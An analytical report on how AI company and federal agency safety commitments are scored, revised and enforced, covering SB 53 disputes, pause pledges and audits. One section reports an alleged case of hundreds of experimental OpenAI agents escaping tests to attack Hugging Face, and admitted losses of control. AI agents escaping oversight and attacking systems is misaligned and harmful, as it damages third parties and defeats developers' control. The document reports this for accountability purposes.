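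The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and publishes only averages in its grade table. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that one gave an A, one a C and one an F. This matters most when companies' scores are close. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising one grade by one step would add 0.01 to a company's overall score, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

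The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent. It could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for each of their 480 scores, so a company can identify the exact judgment it disputes. But experts can consider quality, which a yes-or-no indicator doesn't measure. A careful safety test and a superficial one might both earn a point for "internal red-teaming", but a good reviewer would grade them differently.

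### Kept promises or the reviewers' standards

Most of the index doesn't measure whether companies kept their promises. Its indicators include scores on safety benchmarks, work for the military, protection of whistleblowers and positions on legislation. A company can do badly on all of these without breaking a promise. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the previous edition, blurs this difference. Its headline is about commitments, but its text mainly argues that companies fall short of "emerging global standards", which they may never have agreed to meet.

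Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, promising to publish a safety framework. Alibaba Cloud did not sign. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither company had published one by June 2026, and both got a D- for safety frameworks. The same grade may be right as a measure of how risky their practices are, but it doesn't show that only Z.ai broke a promise.

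The evidence behind the grades can still show that a company broke or weakened a promise. For example, the reviewers criticized four companies for retreating from pledges to pause development. But readers have to find such cases in the text, because the overall grade combines them with everything else.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute promotes, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Reviewers could give both indicators little weight, but a company shouldn't lose credit for transparency because it sincerely disagrees with the statement.

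Answering the survey also lets a company supply favorable evidence that isn't public. The five companies that replied took the top five places. That could be because good companies are more willing to answer, because answers lead to better grades, or both. xAI stopped answering in 2026 and fell from fourth to seventh, though the reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Like Wang and colleagues, it also finds it hard to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

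According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several prominent members of its panel share its concerns. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It chose the reviewers itself, based on their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also openly wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

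The companies' ranking is better evidence than their letter grades, because how harsh the grades are depends on who does the grading. A panel of equally qualified experts who thought catastrophe unlikely might rank the companies in much the same order but give most of them a full letter grade higher, especially for existential safety. That doesn't make the grades wrong, since people who worry about a risk are often the ones who know most about it, and anyone can check the evidence that the institute publishes with the grades.

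Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is partly fair because one indicator, for example, concerns protections that stop users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which are much harder to provide once the weights are public. But Mistral could publish a full safety framework or a whistleblowing policy and still release its weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have also released model weights, and both scored more than twice as high.

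Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited as evidence that more than half of them took part. Participation is weak evidence of better safety, and five companies had also answered the previous survey, when the institute graded eight companies instead of nine.

### Where the two scorecards agree

Only four companies appear in both scorecards. The White House study covers Google as a whole, while the institute grades Google DeepMind, Google's AI division.

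| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.10 | 1.32 |

The two rankings are the same except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Without the commitment on society's greatest challenges, the White House scores produce exactly the same order as the institute's. The institute has no equivalent of that commitment, which may fully explain the difference, although the companies also had 18 months to change between the White House study and the latest index.

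This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those either match a given order or differ from it only by swapping two adjacent companies, so two unrelated rankings would agree this closely one time in six. The scorecards also draw on many of the same published documents, so a company with a large staff writing detailed reports will tend to do well in both, whether or not its models are safer.

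The scores differ much more than the rankings, and the different dates can't explain that. According to press coverage, the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) gave Meta an F in December 2024, the same month Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. They gave Meta 67%, tying it with Amazon for fifth place out of 16. Meta had published enough to meet a minimum standard on two-thirds of the indicators taken from its pledge, but the institute's reviewers gave its safety practices as a whole a failing grade.

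## Checking AI companies against safety frameworks they can rewrite

The White House commitments are vague, but the companies that signed them can't edit them. By contrast, a company writes its own safety framework, decides when to revise it, and usually judges whether it has complied. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to track changes to the framework as well as the company's conduct.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

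In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), promising to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

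The Seoul text also allows the companies' approaches to change. They "may evolve", provided that the companies publish the changes and the reasons. This clause covers everything in paragraphs I to VIII, including the pledge in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy. It can be read in two ways, and nobody has the authority to decide which is right. Read literally, it would let a company drop even that pledge and still honor the text, as long as it explained the change publicly. On a stricter reading, only the methods can change, because the companies also promised to manage risks effectively and that aim stays fixed.

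### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, tracks the frameworks. In December 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 of them and noted that four more companies had joined the original 16.

| Signatories | Number | Published a framework | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| Joined later | 4 | 2 | 50% |
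| All | 20 | 12 | 60% |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, so any of them that missed the February deadline were less than two months late. The other eight still had none at the end of the year. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

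The deadline probably did some good, and few other voluntary commitments have left such clear evidence of an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. All twelve existed by March, so at least seven companies must have announced theirs within about three months, around the date they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks well before the deadline, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* notes. Anthropic's first version dates from eight months before the Seoul summit.

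Publishing a framework is only the output, though. METR also recorded which elements each framework contained.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
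| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every published framework includes a policy for changing it, but three leave out the thresholds. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contain thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development, which were the core of the Seoul pledge. By this stricter test, six of the 20 signatories (30%) did what they promised, compared with the 60% that published a framework.

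The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, was stricter still. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the original 16 had not fulfilled every component of the pledge. Meta was one of the ten, although METR credits its framework with all three core elements. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

Assessments differ partly because the commitments are vaguely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them. It also found that a company adopting the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, compared with a median of about 18%.

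### Adherence and retention

A checker needs two separate measures for a text that changes. *Adherence* is how much of the framework in force on the day of a release the company carried out. *Retention* is how much of the original framework survives:

adherence = duties carried out ÷ duties in force on the release date

retention = original duties still in force at the same strength or stronger ÷ original duties

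Suppose a company's first framework contains ten duties, and the company fulfills all of them for its first model. Before the second model, it deletes one duty, softens another from "will pause" to "will consider pausing", and adds two reporting duties. Before the third model, it deletes one more duty, softens another, and adds a new one.

| Release | Duties in force | Carried out | Adherence | Retention |
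|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Second model | 11 | 11 | 100% | 80% |
| Third model | 11 | 11 | 100% | 60% |

The company has never broken its framework, and the framework has grown by one duty, but the company has removed or weakened four of the original ten. A company that ignores one of its duties can also raise its adherence score by deleting that duty.

A fall in retention doesn't always mean a company has weakened its framework, since it may have replaced a poor test with a better one. A checker should therefore publish the list of changes and the company's reasons along with the percentage. For the Seoul signatories, a sensible starting point for measuring retention is the framework in force in February 2025, when their promise came due. For Anthropic, that is the second of the nine versions in METR's *Published company policies*, which dates it to October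 2024. Anthropic issued four of the nine between February and May 2026, so a checker who saved only one copy that spring could easily apply the wrong version to a release.

### The pause pledges

In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks contained the full core of the Seoul pledge seven months earlier.

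| Company | Version METR counted, December 2025 | Version in the July 2026 index | What the reviewers objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Version 3.2, April 2026 | A commitment to pause became "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | The same, dated April 2025 | Requirements can change in response to competitors' behavior |
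| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Pause commitments in earlier versions are effectively void |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | The pause commitment is weaker |

OpenAI's row has the same document in both columns. METR correctly counted it as containing conditions for halting development. Under the wording METR quotes, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The institute's reviewer objected to an exception elsewhere in the document, which a yes-or-no table can't show.

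Meta's revision shows why a checker has to compare frameworks duty by duty. The older text defined thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and said that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". By the institute's summary, a model now counts as critical if continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which is an easier threshold to reach, and the framework also covers loss of control over AI. Meta therefore lowered the threshold and covered more risks but, in the reviewer's judgment, weakened what it commits to do when a model reaches that threshold. An overall score for the framework could easily have risen despite the weaker commitment.

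There is less evidence for the index's finding than its headline suggests, because the detailed discussion attributes the criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to only one of the seven reviewers. But the frameworks are public and most carry dates, so anyone who doubts the reviewer can compare them.

The companies' main reason is competition. If one company stops, a rival will build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with less care. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would want several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None has committed to going first or defined what would trigger a pause and who would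 decide when it was over.

The argument about competitors is serious, and a lone pause might well achieve little. But the companies also had competitors in May 2024, when they signed a pledge that made no exception for competition. A conditional pledge is also much harder to check, because an outsider would have to know how dangerous a company's model was, what its rivals were doing and how much the company knew about them. If four companies each promise to pause only when the other three do, all four can continue without violating their frameworks.

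### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

It is hard to establish whether a company has followed its safety framework, even when the text hasn't changed. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Since January, California's SB 53 had required large AI companies to follow their own frameworks, so the alleged failure was potentially a breach of the law.

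OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI cited substitute tests and internal experts' judgment in saying the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

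To settle the dispute, an investigator would first need to know what the framework meant before the release. Earlier minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews these decisions, could show whether its members had always read the rule that way. If so, the safety report only clarified the rule, but if they adopted the reading while preparing this release, OpenAI changed the rule to fit the model. The investigator would then need the autonomy test results and proof that OpenAI had set the pass mark before seeing them.

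OpenAI's argument about the wording looks weak, because it had ample opportunity to fix an ambiguous rule before it mattered. Its argument about autonomy could be sound, but outsiders cannot tell. The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would not say whether it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53's requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also promises to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

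OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these releases mention no tiers. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This answer is reasonable for cyber offense, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical", but not for loss of control, which, according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

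This dispute should be fairly easy to resolve. Three releases, each with a tier for four kinds of risk, make 12 tiers. If OpenAI can produce 12 tiers that it assigned before the release dates, it did the assessments, and the dispute is then only about whether the framework also required it to publish them. Otherwise, it didn't follow its own framework. At a maximum of $1 million per violation, OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if a court counts each release as a violation, or up to $12 million if it counts each missing tier.

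Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards for a "critical" model while still developing it. Since Astra was rated "critical", a checker would want to know, besides the release date, when OpenAI first recognized that Astra had reached that level and what protections were in place from then on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

California has since sued over OpenAI's conduct during testing, as its Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced in November. According to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.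 The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If that is true, it makes deliberate neglect less likely but is also evidence against the claim of constant oversight. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal policies, the alerts from its monitoring systems and records of when staff read those alerts. The attorney general has already subpoenaed the company and complains of getting little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

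The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how it defines a loss of control and how many cases it missed. A company with better monitoring would find more incidents.

The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its cover, not SB 53. Four nonprofits used the same unfair competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Such suits can challenge misleading assurances that a company made outside its safety framework, so removing a promise from the framework doesn't necessarily end the legal risk. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

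### When the framework becomes law

SB 53 requires a large AI developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Developers therefore have a legal duty in California to follow their frameworks, and a public official can demand evidence. But each company still chooses most of the rules it must follow. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Forlini. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

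The fines are small for the companies the law covers. It applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Being found in breach of its own safety rules would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

A binding framework also gives the company a reason to promise less, since every specific test it commits to is another way it could break the law. A promise to take "appropriate steps" carries little of that risk. The company can also limit the risk by keeping its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, one developed voluntarily and one for legal compliance. Anthropic's compliance framework mainly covers models it has released to customers, and only some internal uses.

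Still, the legal requirements seem to have widened what the companies assess, even if the pledge to pause is no firmer. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows that Anthropic's compliance framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a large-scale harm, while its voluntary policy reserves "catastrophic" for extremes such as threats to humanity's existence. OpenAI's compliance framework covers loss of control, which its voluntary one leaves out.

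New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same language as California on thresholds. A company must describe how it defines and assesses them, but the states don't specify where to set them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. In a passage quoted by METR, it requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company could still move its thresholds, but it couldn't delete them all or let its models pass the last one without defining another.

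### What outside auditors could check

The companies hold most of the evidence that would settle these disputes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an outside reviewer assess whether a company follows its framework. Such a review doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a very weak framework could pass.

Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to commission independent reviews by the spring of 2025. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no independent review of any company's safety evaluations in 2026. Outsiders do test some models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, which limits their independence. OpenAI also disclosed that some external testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", too late to protect against risks inside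 the company during that period.

Illinois law will require outside audits starting in 2028. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, though no law requires them to.

A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that each company's new internal safety team and its auditor are "to monitor model safety". The internal controls, with minimum standards due a month later, should ensure that models don't access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance with the accord. None of these tasks is to check whether the company followed its own safety framework.

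All six signatories have published frameworks that an auditor could check them against, but some of these frameworks would be of little use. In METR's December 2025 count, Nvidia's framework had no capability thresholds, and the framework from xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, had no conditions for halting development.

| Question about the auditors | What the accord's deadlines settle | What a useful audit would need |
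|---|---|---|
| What may they inspect? | Nothing | Every dated version of the framework, test results, release decisions, incident logs and interviews with staff |
| Who chooses and pays them? | The company hires them | A regulator or independent body that selects them, with fees the company can't withhold |
| When do they finish? | Nothing, as Stan notes | A date for the first findings, and for each major release after that |
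| What do they publish? | Nothing | The scope, the releases examined, the findings and any records the company refused to provide |

An audit can be useful even when the company pays for it, since companies pay their financial auditors too. Payment matters more when the company also controls the audit's scope and can keep the result private, as some New York employers did when they paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it. Publishing companies' refusals to give auditors information would be particularly valuable. If OpenAI's auditor asked for the Safety Advisory Group's minutes on GPT-5.3-Codex and didn't get them, reporting that would inform the public even if the auditor reached no conclusion about the model.

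Good auditors may also be scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in a critique of an OpenAI policy proposal that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. This is a strong objection to asking auditors to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to compliance reviews. An auditor can check whether OpenAI assigned 12 tiers, or whether a company ran the tests in its framework before releasing a model, without new methods for evaluating AI risk.

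## Why commitments go unimplemented

Finding that an agency or company has broken a commitment doesn't reveal why, and different causes need different remedies. A fine won't give an agency the data scientists it lacks, but it might work well on a company that has the staff and prefers to keep its results private.

Researchers, auditors and the organizations themselves have offered six main explanations, and each predicts something that a checker could look for.

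| Explanation | What a checker should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too little staff, money or expertise | Organizations with more resources do more, and cheap tasks get done before expensive ones |
| Vague text | The same organizations do better under clear instructions |
| Weak or changing leadership | Work speeds up when senior officials pay attention and stalls when they leave |
| No penalty | Commitments with enforced penalties do better than the rest |
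| Policy reversal | Work stalls around a change of administration, and duties that are hard to repeal do better |
| Deliberate symbolic compliance | Organizations skip even cheap safeguards and try to keep outsiders from checking |

A single failure can have several causes. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, sorted the causes earlier researchers had proposed into five groups: the content of the policy, its institutional context, the commitment of the people carrying it out, their capacity, and the support or opposition of interested groups. He listed capacity and commitment separately because officials can have one without the other. He also found that two decades of research had produced no widely accepted causal theory of implementation.

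Early implementation researchers mostly studied failures, which they blamed on unclear policies, insufficient resources, poor compliance and political opposition. Their work earned the nickname "misery research", according to *Never the twain shall meet?*, a comparison of two schools of implementation research. Finding that nine out of ten failed programs were short of staff would reveal little about why they failed unless successful programs were short of staff less often. Much of the writing on AI commitments also focuses on failures without comparing them with successes.

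### Seventy agreements

A program can also fail even when it has money and nobody opposes it. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration set aside $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, which it expected to create 3,000 jobs, largely for unemployed members of minority groups. The main project was an aircraft hangar to be leased to an airline. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later article, notes that local people seemed to favor the project and there was little apparent conflict. Six years later the program had probably produced no more than 100 jobs.

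Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984), first published in 1973, attributes the failure to the number of separate agreements the program needed. For instance, the worker training plan required approval from the airline, the Economic Development Administration, two other federal departments and a state agency. They negotiated for almost two years before one of the federal departments vetoed the plan.

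Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements in all. If each has the same chance of success and none affects the others, the chance that all of them succeed is:

chance of success = (chance of each agreement)^70

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 49% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | About 1 in 1,600 |
| 80% | About 1 in 6 million |

So even if every participant is almost certain to agree, the program is slightly more likely to fail than succeed.

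The arithmetic is correct but rests on doubtful assumptions. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) concluded that the probabilities have no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of how programs are carried out. The model treats each refusal as final, for example, but in practice officials can revise a proposal and ask again. If every request, including a repeat, has a 90% chance of success, allowing one repeat after a refusal raises the chance of getting each agreement to 99%, and the chance of getting all 70 from 1 in 1,600 to about half. Allowing a second repeat raises the chance of getting all 70 to 93%.

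Agreements also tend to succeed or fail together. By April 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine safeguard fields for each of 90 high-impact AI systems, or 810 fields. If each field had an independent 99% chance of being filled in, the chance of completing them all would be about 1 in 3,400. Filling in a spreadsheet field is much easier than negotiating with an airline, but the department surely completed them all mainly because someone decided to finish the whole list.

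The model doesn't fit the early federal AI failures very well either. The AI in Government Act had four requirements with deadlines, three of which were each assigned to a single central office. OPM, the personnel office, had to send Congress a plan for an AI job category and then create the category, and OMB had to issue a memo. Each task needed some internal approvals, but far fewer than 70 agreements, and both offices still missed their deadlines. The fourth requirement fits the model better because it depended on OMB's missing memo.

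### Staff, money and expertise

Lawrence and colleagues attributed the failures they found in 2022 mainly to a lack of "bureaucratic capacity", meaning that agencies had too few staff, too little technical expertise and no committed leaders. They cite earlier research that found such failures come more often from insufficient capacity than from officials' opposition to a policy. But they inferred the cause from the poor results without measuring any agency's capacity, and they say they can't rule out other explanations.

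The counts allow a rough test of whether staff shortages explain missing AI inventories. Of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 62% had no inventory, compared with 90 of the 95 smaller agencies (95%). A shortage of staff could explain this gap, but small agencies also probably had less AI to list, and the instructions didn't clearly require them to file an empty inventory.

The 2024 compliance plans offer a better test, because even agencies without AI had to file a statement saying so. Wang and colleagues found that 55 of 86 agencies had filed a plan or such a statement, counting each parent agency once.

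| Agencies | Filed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Other agencies with at least 1,000 employees | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| The rest | 25 of 51 | 49% |

Supervision seems to matter more than size. The agencies in the middle row have more staff than those in the last but did only slightly better, and with 11 agencies the difference could easily be chance. The agencies in the first row did much better than both. They are covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which gave OMB more authority over their finances. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the first-row agencies are also mostly the largest, and a small agency could comply with a short statement that it had no AI.

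Agencies mostly blame a lack of resources. Twenty-eight of the 42 plans identified barriers to using AI responsibly. Common barriers were unclear rules and a lack of money, expertise, computing infrastructure and access to good data. The Department of Commerce called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. Only 20 agencies asked Congress for staff to support their chief AI officer, and outside the Department of Defense the requests ranged from one to nine full-time posts.

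These complaints are believable, but an agency that wants a larger budget has a reason to make them. Commerce also filed its plan even though it lacked the money. A staff shortage explains missing practices much better than missing documents, since one official can write a plan in a few weeks, while testing dozens of systems takes engineers.

Money doesn't guarantee the practices either. The Department of Defense requested far more money for its digital and AI office than any other agency did for its AI chief, yet that office left most of its Responsible AI posts empty and let its council lapse for months. The office lacked people to do this work partly because its leaders had other priorities, and an organization's capacity for a task often depends on such choices.

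### The staff cuts of 2025

The large federal staff cuts of 2025 should have made the safeguards harder to carry out. The early evidence is mixed and comes from only a handful of cases.

The Department of Health and Human Services announced in March 2025 that it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, and it posted no update to its AI inventory around the April 2026 deadline. That fits the explanation that agencies lack the resources to meet their commitments, although the department had no deployed high-impact systems to report on. Veterans Affairs said in July 2025 that it expected to lose nearly 30,000 employees, about 6% of its workforce, by the end of September, but it made more progress on the safeguards than any other agency. Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) roughly $75 billion that summer, yet its parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), posted its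 safeguard answers three months late.

Total staff numbers are a crude measure, because an agency could lose thousands of clerks and keep its entire AI team, or lose only the two people who understood the inventory. The Small Business Administration attributed its late inventory to staff turnover and missing documentation. This is a plausible example of how small losses can do a lot of damage, but it relies on the agency's own account of its delay.

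A proper study would count the people working on AI governance at each agency in January 2025 and again a year later, then compare the change with how many of the agency's original high-impact systems had received safeguards. It would also need to separate people who left from people reassigned to buying or building AI, because reassignment would suggest changed priorities, even though both reduce the governance staff.

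### Vague instructions

There is good evidence that vague text caused some of the early failures. Executive Order 13859 required certain agencies to publish plans for regulating AI, but GAO found in 2023 that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had never told agencies which ones the order covered. A missing plan is therefore weak evidence that an agency defied the order. The office disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it send out a list, and GAO had received no news of one by July 2024.

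In that audit, GAO examined 23 agencies and found that ten had met all their own AI requirements, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. The agencies were working from much the same orders and guidance, so vague wording can't by itself explain why the ten did better than the 12. The ten may have had better lawyers, more interested leaders or less AI to deal with.

Some clear requirements also went unmet. Congress gave OPM a deadline to create a job category for AI work. By May 2024, almost two years after the deadline, OPM had estimated the number of AI jobs in government and forecast future needs, but it still hadn't created or updated the category.

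The best evidence that clear wording helps agencies comply is the improvement between 2022 and 2024. In the second round, OMB gave agencies a template, a web address and a way to declare that they had no AI, and many more agencies filed. But the White House was also paying much more attention by then, and the second task may have been easier. To isolate the effect of wording, OMB could send half the agencies a requirement in its usual language and the other half the same requirement with worked examples.

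Definitions must be stable as well as clear. The Treasury complained in its 2024 plan that definitions of AI and acceptable uses had kept changing in the six months since OMB's memo came out.

### Deadlines and attention

Lawrence and colleagues found that requirements with deadlines in the two executive orders were more often verified as implemented, but one more success among the undated requirements would have cut the difference to about two percentage points. When the AI in Government Act is included, the difference almost disappears, with 7 of 26 requirements (27%) verified as implemented with a deadline and 5 of 19 (26%) without. Implementation is also easier to verify when a requirement has a date and a product, so these numbers provide almost no evidence that deadlines make agencies act.

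Attention from above or outside seems to work better. Agencies were supposed to post their first AI inventories by March 2022. After the Stanford white paper came out that December, eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation within about eight months. They were unlikely to have hired many AI experts in that time, so at least some could probably have complied from the start.

It isn't clear whose attention prompted the agencies to respond. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law the same month, and officials may already have been preparing their answers. Almost all the agencies that responded were covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which the researchers took as a sign that the White House had pushed them. The effect also didn't always last. The Small Business Administration was one of the eight, but it didn't publish an actual inventory until 2026.

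Agencies could also have weak AI leadership even after naming a leader. Most of the chief AI officers in 2024 already had another senior job, and some at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that the combined workload was a strain. One interviewee thought members of the council where these officers meet knew too little about AI. Others preferred to appoint insiders, who knew the agency's systems and could meet tight deadlines. These are opinions from a small, anonymous group, and the study doesn't compare agencies with and without full-time officers. Such a comparison would be weak anyway, because only nine of the 80 officers had no other post.

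### Penalties

Agencies and companies usually face no penalty for ignoring an AI commitment, which probably makes them less likely to implement it. Lawrence and colleagues cite the argument that an agency with many tasks and many overseers will neglect the duties that nobody enforces.

New York City's hiring law shows that including a fine isn't enough to make employers comply. An employer's incentive to comply depends on the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A year-long violation could cost $547,500, but the city relied on complaints and received only two in two years. If an employer thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost is about $550, which is unlikely to persuade it to buy a bias audit.

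Some commitments were largely met even without a penalty. All 24 of the main federal agencies filed compliance plans in 2024, and at least seven AI companies announced safety frameworks around the date they had promised in Seoul. Both commitments required one visible document by a known date, so outsiders could easily name the organizations that hadn't produced it. The prospect of embarrassment may have motivated them as a fine would. But these documents were also cheap to produce, and embarrassment probably wouldn't be enough to make a company delay a profitable model.

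California's SB 53 may eventually allow a cleaner test of whether enforcement affects implementation. A researcher could compare how closely a company follows its legally enforceable framework with how closely it follows a similar voluntary promise. The company's size and expertise would be the same in both cases, but it would probably have chosen easier promises for the enforceable framework.

### Changes of administration

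Officials may put little effort into a policy that they expect the next president to cancel. Lawrence and colleagues raise this possibility for Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020 after losing the election. They could confirm that agencies had carried out only two of its 16 requirements, compared with nine of the 23 in his order of February 2019.

That is only limited support for the idea, because 12 of the 16 were unknown and only two were confirmed failures. The AI in Government Act fits the idea less well. Officials had good reason to expect the Act to last, since a president can't revoke a statute, yet four of its six requirements were confirmed failures. Neither comparison is strong, because there are so few requirements and the tasks are so different.

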